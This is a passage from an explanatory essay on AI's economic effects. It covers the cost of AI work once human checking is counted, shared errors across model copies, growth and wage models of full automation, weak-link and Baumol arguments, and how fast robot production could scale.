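| Cost per job, with a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
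| Person alone | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| AI alone | $50 | $3.85 | $0.30 |
| AI with a human check | $75 | $28.85 | $25.30 |
| AI with a check, 30 percent redone | $105 | $58.85 | $55.30 |

When the cost of checking and redoing work is included, AI is the more expensive choice today but clearly the cheaper one a year later. After that, cheaper computing saves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cost is human labour. Further savings have to come from AI that makes fewer mistakes or from work that is easier to check. Another reader of the same article made this point, calling the full cost of finished work "the price of trust" and expecting it to fall much more slowly than benchmark prices.

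### Do the copies add up to a workforce?

Epoch AI's estimate of seven million digital workers is small compared with a world workforce of about 3.5 billion people. Epoch AI raised this objection itself and accepted that so few workers would not produce explosive growth, even if they could fully replace people.

But the number of possible copies is growing quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Capacity for running agents has recently grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, 7 million copies would become 3 billion in about four years. Shortages of memory, electricity or money could slow the growth well before then. If they don't, the objection that there are too few copies will not hold for long.

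The world workforce is also the wrong comparison for many purposes, because it includes farmers, builders and nurses, whose work is largely physical. Copies of the software can all work in a single occupation. Seven million digital workers doing only accounting would outnumber American accountants by more than four to one.

A more lasting difficulty is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two accountants each overlook 10 percent of the errors in a ledger. If their oversights are independent, having one check the other's work leaves only about 1 percent undetected. If two copies of a model overlook the same 10 percent, the second check finds no new errors. A widely used model that misreads a tax rule could also harm millions of people in one filing season, while an accountant who misreads it harms only her own clients.

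Errors shared by every copy have partial remedies. A developer that finds the fault can correct it in every copy, which no profession can do with its members. Repeating a task can also expose occasional mistakes, because a model's output varies somewhat between runs. In the bookkeeping tests described earlier, models seldom got the same task right eight times in a row. Repetition cannot expose an error that training has built into the weights. A second model from another developer might, although developers train on much of the same text and their models may share some faults. Firms can probably tolerate shared errors in routine work where mistakes do little harm, but such errors are a serious reason for caution where a single one could do great damage.

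Agents also still need supervision. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. If each hour's worth of work took someone 15 minutes to check, one reviewer could oversee the output of four workers. Agents doing the work of 140 million people would then need 35 million full-time reviewers, and adding chips would not supply those people.

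Even with supervision as heavy as this, each person could produce four times as much of this work, a very large gain compared with most technologies. The burden should also shrink as models improve. Managers do not redo everything their staff produce, and programmers already use automatic tests to catch many faults in code. But if a firm uses more copies of the same model to do the checking, shared errors become a problem again.

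The most fundamental objection is that adding AI is unlike adding workers, because AI can do only parts of a job that a new employee could do in full. A thousand AI copies that can post invoices but can't reassure a worried client are not equivalent to a thousand accountants. Epoch AI accepts this, and says that its figure of 7 million digital workers does not mean OpenAI could do 7 million people's jobs.

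Epoch replies that the count becomes more meaningful as AI learns to do more tasks. Eventually it would understate AI's economic effect, because AI would also do things that no person can. Even AI that can do only a limited range of tasks could matter a great deal. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 could do a debugging job for $1 to $10 that would earn a software engineer $50 to $100, and thinks a price gap this large could affect the jobs of tens of millions of people.

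The reply shows that AI can change the demand for workers without replacing whole workers, but not that the economy would grow as if millions of people had joined it. For example, an office whose software can post unlimited invoices can still take on only as many clients as its human staff have time to see.

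## Growth and wages if machines can do all valuable work

Several economists have studied an economy in which machines can do every kind of valuable work, so a shortage of human workers never limits output. Such machines would be AGI but would not have to be superintelligent. Most of these economists conclude that output would grow faster and that labour's share of income would fall. They disagree about how much faster output would grow and whether wages would rise or collapse.

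### Why labour limits growth now

If an accounting firm with ten accountants buys ten computers, each accountant gets far more done. A second computer each helps a little, and a third hardly at all. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes the same pattern for a whole economy. If machines keep multiplying while the workforce and the technology stay the same, workers eventually have about as many machines as they can use, and another adds very little. Meanwhile, more machines wear out and need replacing. An economy that saves a fixed share of its income therefore ends up using all its savings to replace worn-out machines, and growth stops.

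More machines cannot make up for a shortage of people, because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most about one. Rich countries have avoided this limit because technology has made each worker more effective, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Korinek (2023) make this point in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models revised in September 2025.

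A society can turn this year's output into more machines, but not into more adults. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that investment can increase every other input as important as labour. Davidson thinks labour used to be less of an exception. Until about 1880, more output let more people survive and have children, the larger population had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. World growth sped up as a result, passing 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth per head settled at a steady rate.

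AI that could replace workers would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce, because factories could make the replacements.

### Growth from machines that need no workers

Suppose that K dollars' worth of machines, including chips and robots, can produce goods without any workers, and that each dollar's worth produces A dollars of output a year. Yearly output is then A × K. If people invest a fraction s of it in new machines, and a fraction d of the old machines wears out, then

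change in K = sAK − dK.

Dividing by K gives

growth rate = s × A − d.

Output grows at the same rate as the stock of machines. This growth never slows down, because new machines do not depend on a limited number of workers.

Suppose an economy has a saving rate of 0.3 and annual depreciation of 0.05. If each dollar of machines produces a third of a dollar a year, the economy grows by 0.3 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year. If each dollar of machines produces a full dollar, it grows by 25 percent. Machines have completely replaced workers in both cases, but output doubles in 14 years in the first and in just over three in the second.

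Full replacement therefore lets growth continue through investment alone, but it does not determine the growth rate. In this example, growth of 30 percent a year would require about $1.17 of output per dollar of machines. If each dollar of machines produced a third of a dollar of output, the economy would grow by only 28 percent a year even if people consumed nothing and invested everything.

US figures give a rough idea of what is realistic. Erdil and Besiroglu put the country's capital stock at $70 trillion, and Trammell and Korinek put its 2024 output at $29 trillion, or about 41 cents of output per dollar of capital. With the same saving and depreciation, that ratio would give growth of about 7 percent. But today's output also requires 165 million workers. If the chips and robots to replace them cost $100,000 per worker, the capital stock would rise to $86.5 trillion, output per dollar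 of capital would fall to about 34 cents, and growth would be 5 percent.

That figure could be much higher if AI workers are so cheap that firms use many more of them with each building and machine, or if technology keeps improving. In the second case, A and the growth rate would rise every year. Trammell and Korinek find that saving is unlikely to fall fast enough to prevent this acceleration, because investors also earn a higher return on better machines.

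An earlier, longer version of the survey (Trammell and Korinek 2020) describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson that includes both effects. Robots in this model can do human work from the start, but they cost more than people. Machines become twice as productive every two years, and wages rise, until robots are worth buying. Growth then jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year because relative prices have changed, not because machines have gained a new ability.

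### Three arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review three ways in which AI that broadly replaces workers could raise world growth to 30 percent a year.

Their first argument considers new ideas as well as the accumulation of machines and AI workers. Twice as many machines and AI workers should produce about twice as much. But a larger economy can also pay for more research, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. This feedback loop resembles the one Davidson finds in earlier history, with AI workers in place of additional people. Ideas get harder to find, and by the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu use, 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32 percent. Growth would still accelerate if 1 percent more machines and AI workers raised output by more than 0.68 percent.

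The second argument does not require technological progress and depends on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that software can match its efficiency. At the hardware prices they used, an AI worker would cost about $15,000. In their model, growth then exceeds 30 percent if people save at least 20 percent of income, as many Western countries have done. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000, and explosive growth would require people to save everything. But they expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would bring that cost below $10,000 within a decade.

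This calculation leaves out the cost of robots and extrapolates a long way. Growth of 30 percent from a saving rate of 20 percent means that each dollar of capital produces about $1.50 a year, nearly four times the American figure. In the model, this requires more than sixty times as many workers per dollar of buildings and equipment as today. The model also uses an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and capital, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87. With a lower elasticity, large numbers of AI workers would add less output, and growth would be slower.

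The third argument allows for some tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of tasks practically free, people concentrate on the remaining 10 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output would then rise 100-fold. That is growth of 58 percent a year if the rise takes ten years, but less than 17 percent if it takes thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least, because it assumes an almost unlimited supply of automated work. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

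### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

Natural resources will certainly limit growth in the long run, but current use leaves room for expansion. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise roughly 100-fold even if energy and land use had to rise in proportion. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach that limit in less than 18 years. Explosive growth could therefore happen, but it could not last long unless technology reduced the land and energy needed per unit of output.

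Factories and power stations also take time to build. China's economy grew by 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent at its fastest. Erdil and Besiroglu do not think doubling the faster rate is far-fetched when AI can help with the building. China's example only partly supports their view, because China was catching up with countries that had already developed the technology.

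Governments could restrict AI, which Erdil and Besiroglu compare to nuclear arms control. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, yet people smuggled out the machines and the plans. A country that restricted AI would also see its rivals grow richer and stronger. Delaying AI by some years seems much easier than delaying it by several decades.

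People may also prefer other people for some services, such as therapy or teaching, or may not trust AI to make important decisions unsupervised. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would still rise eightfold if people kept doing a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were as low as one third. They consider this enough for explosive growth if it happens in less than a decade. The limit is closer to eight years, which is very fast for a change in how a whole economy works, so the objection is stronger than their verdict of "very unlikely" suggests.

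Nine obstacles could together be likely to prevent explosive growth even if each is unlikely to do so alone. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the obstacles would tend to be overcome together, since AI powerful enough to overcome one would probably help with the others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all tasks, and that high confidence either way is a mistake.

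Davidson also considers explosive growth plausible but far from certain, and he thinks stagnation is plausible too. Population growth is slowing, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as well. If ideas keep getting harder to find and machines do not make up the shortfall in researchers, growth in output per person will decline. The same theory that predicts explosive growth with AI therefore implies a slowdown without it, so it is not safe to assume that growth will stay at 2 percent.

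### What could happen to wages

Trammell and Korinek are more confident about growth and the labour share than about wages. Their main cases for automated production, as long as technology keeps making machines more productive, are these:

| Conditions | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Keep accelerating |
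| Machines are perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Land is scarce, and machines are imperfect substitutes | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Land is scarce, and machines are perfect substitutes | Higher but steady | Falls to zero | Fall towards zero |
| Machines can build machines, but consumer goods still need people | Keeps accelerating | Can stay constant | Keep accelerating |

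Wages can rise while the labour share falls to zero if output grows much faster than wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If newcomers have different skills from existing workers, the existing workers gain as a group, although those whose skills are most similar to the newcomers' may lose. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills, wages return to their original level once investment has caught up with the larger workforce.

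Scarce land worsens the outlook for workers because machines compete with people for it, but it limits growth much less. Natural resources account for under 5 percent of income. If land accounted for 5 percent and machines for nearly all the rest, productivity gains of 1 percent a year would produce annual growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when capital accounts for a third.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. As robots improve, investors may put their money into robots instead of tools for people. An accountant whose firm stops updating her software will produce less, even if no robot can do her job.

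*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate AI's Impact on Inequality* (2026) models how AI affects the wages of three groups of workers. In the model, the price of AI sets the wages of people it can replace, so their pay falls even while total output rises. Pay rises faster than GDP for people who build AI or work well alongside it, and keeps pace with GDP for the third group. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the wider literature and calls its predictions for output "radically assumption-sensitive".

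### Restrepo's model of an AGI economy

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes unusually few assumptions about how the economy combines different kinds of work. It treats AGI as a way to turn compute into work. The amount of compute needed to do what a person does in an hour depends on the kind of work. Posting an invoice might take very little, while calming a frightened client might take a great deal.

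He assumes that this cost eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy machines use as part of compute. AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile.

Restrepo then separates two kinds of work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work or its marginal value (the value of a little more of it) also grows without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, running logistics, and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both the amount of the work and its marginal value stay within bounds. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, design and academic economics may be supplementary.

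Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose accounting were a bottleneck and only people did it. As machines expanded everything else, the fixed supply of accounting would hold the economy back more and more, and the value of another hour of it would rise without limit. The compute needed to do that hour's work costs a finite amount, so eventually the work would be worth more than the compute. People can keep doing bottleneck work alongside machines, but growth no longer depends on them. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, because its value might never rise enough to justify the compute.

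Once machines can supply every bottleneck, human work simply adds to what compute produces. If all work is a bottleneck, the result is

output = v × (Q + H),

where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to copy all human work, and v is the output that one unit of compute produces.

Suppose a unit of compute produces $5 of output, and AI needs 10 units to do an hour of an accountant's work. Her hour is worth $50, because hiring her frees 10 units for other uses. She cannot charge more, because the client would buy the compute instead. If the economy has 990 units of compute and her hour is the only human labor, output is $5,000 and her share is 1 percent. If compute grows tenfold, output rises to $49,550, but she still earns $50, and her share falls to about 0.1 percent.

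Pay for the supplementary work that machines leave to people also stays below the cost of the compute that could do it, because employers would automate the work if pay rose above that cost. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

### How much compute it would take

Restrepo supports the assumption of abundant compute with estimates of world computing capacity, which rose from 10^15 operations a second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007. He puts the current figure at 10^21, based on an estimate for early 2023, and cites 10^54 as a possible long-run figure. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second.

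These figures also imply that the labour share would not collapse as soon as AGI arrived. The brains of the world's 3.5 billion workers perform between 3.5 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^27 operations a second, thousands to millions of times the machine capacity of 2023. If copying their work takes about as much computing as their brains do, people would at first supply nearly all the effective compute. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, machine capacity would catch up around 2030 on the low estimate and 2036 on the high one, after which the labour share could fall quickly.

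The conclusion does not depend on the figure of 10^54. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 10^40 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^32 a second, are physically feasible on Earth alone. Even with the high estimate for the brain, human work would then be worth about 1/90,000 of the total.

None of this requires superintelligence. Restrepo distinguishes AGI from AI that improves itself far beyond human ability, and his machines only have to reproduce human work. He finds that output grows at the same rate as compute, or somewhat faster if AI also does scientific research, but growth does not become infinite.

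Finite growth can still be explosive. Compute grew by about 29 percent a year between 1980 and 2007, so an AGI economy that kept up even this pace would nearly reach the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. Restrepo's definition of compute includes the energy for physical work, which is harder to expand than chip production, so the real rate could be much lower.

### Would workers be better or worse off?

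Restrepo argues that the average wage would be higher than in an economy without AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone where nobody used AGI and everyone worked as before. Their output would be worth at least their old wages. If they could earn more there than in the AGI economy, competitive markets would already have arranged their work that way. The group must therefore earn at least as much in the AGI economy as it did before. The argument applies to the group's total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

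It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land, the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for it, and wages could fall. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, but a higher total helps workers only if they own land.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages may collapse. Their model ranks tasks by complexity and has machines take over steadily harder ones. Automation pushes wages up by raising productivity and letting people concentrate on the tasks machines cannot do, but it also pushes them down by leaving fewer tasks that need people. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to how fast capital accumulates.

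An example based on their model shows how the race works. Suppose all tasks count equally, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and there is one unit of labour. In any task that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital | Wage with 6 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
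| 50 percent | 2.25 | 2.94 |
| 75 percent | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 86 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three units of capital, wages more than double when machines can do half the tasks, because people do only the other half and each hour of their work is valuable. Once machines can do three quarters, labour is no longer scarcer than capital. People and machines then compete directly, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. Between these two points, output rises from 3 to 4, while the wage falls by more than half. With twice as much capital, the wage still falls, but later.

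Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

- Under business as usual, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, some tasks always remain, and output and wages grow at about their historical pace.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages first grow and then collapse before automation is complete.
- In the aggressive scenario, the same thing happens within five years, with growth around ten times as fast as under business as usual.
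- In the fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks in a short time but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

Wages could also hold up if society kept enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". Slower automation would help workers too, but the economy would lose a growing amount of output.

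The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, which is the first row of the table. Korinek and Suh follow wages through a period of partial automation, during which wages rise. In the example, wages after full automation are no lower than before any automation, but far below their peak. Workers today are somewhere between the first row and the peak, so a guarantee that wages won't fall below their first-row level offers them little protection.

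Trammell and Korinek add that one cannot tell from today's data how low wages would fall in Korinek and Suh's model, because different versions of the production formula fit the data equally well but imply different final wages.

Restrepo's account of the transition also includes losses for some workers. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate each task gradually and total wages rise, although workers in some occupations are worse off for a while. If algorithms are the limiting factor, firms have spare compute and automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Pay for a skill can then fall suddenly, and it always does when AI learns the last task that kept that skill scarce. Recent AI progress has come from both more compute and better algorithms, so a mixture of steady decline and sudden losses seems likely.

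### The assumptions that carry the result

In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of his assumptions. They doubt that compute can replace athletes, because people watch them for their human effort. But they also show that growth does not require AI to do everything. AI only needs to do a set of tasks whose expansion lets output grow without limit, so human athletes need not hold the economy back.

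Their objection to constant returns to scale is more serious. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and labour doubles output. That fails if production also needs something that compute and labour can't produce more of, such as a rare mineral. It may also fail on the consumer side, because people want different things as they grow richer and may have enough of some of them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital, such as chips and robots, will become the new bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential. Factories can make more chips and robots, so that bottleneck would only slow growth, whereas a mineral in fixed supply could end it.

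Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain. Wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo also assumes that, because of competition, people earn what their work adds to output, which might stop being true if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

Their last criticism is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, without asking who would pay for it. The yearly improvement in computing power per dollar for ordinary processors fell from 48 percent around 2000 to 8 percent around 2010. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. For language and reasoning, the rapid fall in the price of AI is evidence against this criticism. The criticism is stronger for physical work, which needs robots as well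 as software.

Restrepo finds no runaway growth partly because he fixes the path of compute in advance, so a richer economy cannot speed it up. In the simple model of accumulation, by contrast, a larger economy buys more machines, and better technology makes growth accelerate. Restrepo's finding that the labour share falls is more robust, because it holds whenever compute outgrows the human workforce by a wide enough margin.

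The most demanding assumption is that machines can do every bottleneck task, including the physical ones, at a finite cost. If people still had to do even one of these tasks, its fixed supply would limit everything else, and diminishing returns would set in again. For this reason, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks.

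## The objection that the hardest tasks hold back the rest

A task that only people can do may hold back an economy in which machines do everything else. Economists call such a task a weak link if nothing can take its place. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that the economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal on the shuttle failed after turning brittle in the cold, and the quality of the other parts made no difference.

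The objection applies to widely capable AI, which by definition leaves some paid tasks to people. It holds no matter how good AI becomes at the tasks it can do.

### Output when every task is essential

Economists usually express the objection with this production function:

output = (a₁X₁^r + a₂X₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Each X is the amount of one task, each a is that task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below one, r is negative, so the term for a task shrinks toward zero as its amount grows without limit. A smaller sum means a larger output, because 1/r is also negative. But the terms for the scarce tasks keep the sum from approaching zero, so output stays finite.

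Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and an elasticity of 0.5. Then r is −1, and output is 1 divided by the average of 1/X. If AI makes a share b of the tasks free and unlimited, their terms fall to zero and the average falls from 1 to 1 − b. If the displaced workers do nothing and the others stay on their tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − b). If the displaced workers spread evenly across the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − b) times as much labour, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − b)².

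For other elasticities, the exponents are σ/(1 − σ) and 1/(1 − σ). The table compares an elasticity of 0.5 with one of 0.3, which some economists prefer.

| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
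| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of half of all tasks would make the economy at most four times as large. That would still be an enormous change, adding about 3.5 percent a year to growth if spread over 40 years, or about 7 percent if spread over 20. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, regards even a doubling of productivity as groundbreaking. Weak links are therefore a much better argument against explosive growth than against transformation.

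The figures for workers who move are generous, because they assume that a displaced accountant can do a plumber's job as well as a plumber, while the figures for workers who stay put are too pessimistic for any period longer than a few years. The assumption that workers stay put also affects a widely quoted estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). It supposes that AI does all cognitive labour, valued at a third of US GDP, with infinite productivity. GDP then rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. But the calculation leaves the displaced half of the workforce idle. If those people doubled the amount of labour in the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent, and more once investment caught up.

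### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change how people spend money. In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what became known as Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving sectors take a growing share of spending. A hairdresser today serves about as many customers an hour as one did a century ago, but her pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or she will change jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. People don't give up haircuts for extra televisions, so they spend a larger share of their income on services.

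Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* explains why faster progress in making clothes now adds little to overall growth. Families in the nineteenth century owned one or two changes of clothes and bought more as prices fell. By the middle of the twentieth century most American closets were full, so further price cuts only reduced clothing's share of the budget, and families spent the savings on health care, education and recreation.

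This effect can be strong. In the accounting office from the first section, if AI multiplies the amount of preparing by 100 and the elasticity is 0.5, preparing falls from half of the office's spending to about 1 percent, and reviewing rises to about 99 percent.

Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers rose only to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one would produce this result, since prices fell faster than use grew.

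Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), worked out what the cost disease implies for AI. In their model, automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, while cheaper machines lower it. They simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year, so it approaches full automation without reaching it. Growth settles at a steady rate, and the machines' share of income levels off at about a third. People keep earning the other two thirds while doing a shrinking share of the tasks, because the work they still do is essential and expensive.

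Aghion and colleagues also show that when the elasticity is below one, growth explodes only if machines take over every task. When it is exactly one, automating a large enough part of production and research can make growth explode.

### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones, who is also the author of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and Tonetti tried to put numbers on this theory using US data. They begin with a point that is easy to miss. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that moment the firm gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly doesn't. They split growth in TFP as follows:

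TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as higher quality. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year. Over the same period, an average of 35 percent of income went to machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together, these figures give TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year.

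They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving but only at the tasks they already did. By 2023, the cost disease would have cut the machines' share of income from its actual 42 percent to almost nothing, so their improvement would hardly matter. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth. By this account, growth came mainly from giving machines new tasks, and much less from making them better at old ones. This suggests that AI would add much more to growth if it kept taking on new kinds of tasks than if it only got better at writing code.

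The weakest part of this work is its measure of automation, because no statistical office records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list each sector's essential tasks and mark which ones machines did at different dates. According to its answers, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

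Everything else depends on that last rate. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could explain almost all growth. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. The tool was also limited to tasks that people did both in 1950 and today, which leaves out kinds of work invented since 1950.

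The result also depends on the choice of elasticity. With 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning productivity would have declined.

The main result has also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all productivity growth, and they called the ChatGPT estimate the "weak link" in their results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The 87 percent figure, from March, is a useful illustration of how weak links work but is too uncertain to serve as a measurement.

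### Slow growth or a slow explosion

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop between output and research, in which better machines also take over more tasks. They run the model at two speeds.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which in practice means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

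The slow projection offers limited reassurance, because ordinary growth today is weak evidence about where automation ends. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do all tasks, all but a vanishing fraction, or all but 3 percent. In the slow projection, these three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years, although one ends in an explosion and another in growth of around half a percent a year. Even the middle case eventually reaches 19 percent a year. This case lies just below the threshold at which growth explodes, and that threshold depends on the same uncertain rate of automation.

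Neither speed fits AI well. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has recently fallen about 13-fold a year, so an advantage of 9.5 points looks small for work at a computer. For plumbing or nursing, it may be too optimistic. The results depend most on the tasks where AI progress is slowest, and historical averages are weak evidence about those tasks.

### Which tasks might stay human

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a task that holds back the rest. Walking is easier than chess for people but harder for machines, a pattern called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human balance, vision and dexterity evolved over millions of years, while evolution has had hardly any time to improve our chess. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades, people will still rewire old buildings and look after confused patients at night.

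*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) clarifies when physical work could hold back growth permanently. If compute is limited, people may keep doing an essential physical task because automating it would take too much compute. If compute grows without limit, they keep doing it only if no finite amount of compute could do the job. That condition is hard to meet, because human bodies already do the work with modest amounts of energy. Physical work therefore seems much more likely to delay growth than to cap it permanently.

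The length of the delay depends partly on how fast factories can build robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but most of these robots are used for research and marketing because they can do little useful work yet. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles only every eight years.

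Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current production would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, so the estimate does not rely on superintelligence.

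Even 10 million robots a year is few compared with 3.5 billion workers. But if output doubled every year after 2030, factories would have built a robot for every current worker before 2040. Shortages of metals or electricity could easily prevent such fast growth, though robots that help build other robots could speed it up. Either way, a breakthrough in robot software would take years to affect most physical work, and forecasts that assume robots can be produced as quickly as software can be copied will predict the change too early.

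Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Understanding AI cites childcare, where affection is part of the service, and coffee shops, where people pay a barista to operate a machine that makes excellent coffee by itself. Korinek told the publication that anything only humans can provide would become relatively more expensive, as services already have.

A taste for human company is a different kind of weak link from a shortage of electricians, because a steelworks needs wiring to expand but does not need baristas. This taste therefore limits growth only to the extent that people lose interest in other goods and services as those become plentiful. Measured growth might then slow because people already had most of what machines could give them, which would hardly be evidence against a transformation.

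Legal responsibility can also keep a task human. Someone has to answer for a company's accounts if they are wrong, and a program cannot lose its licence or go to prison. Reviewing the accounts before signing them may take days, and the number of qualified people limits how many reviews an economy can have. Legislators could change this by making AI companies liable or by requiring insurance. How long the limit lasts therefore depends on politics, as does part of the delay from firms that are slow to reorganise.

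### Weak links as targets

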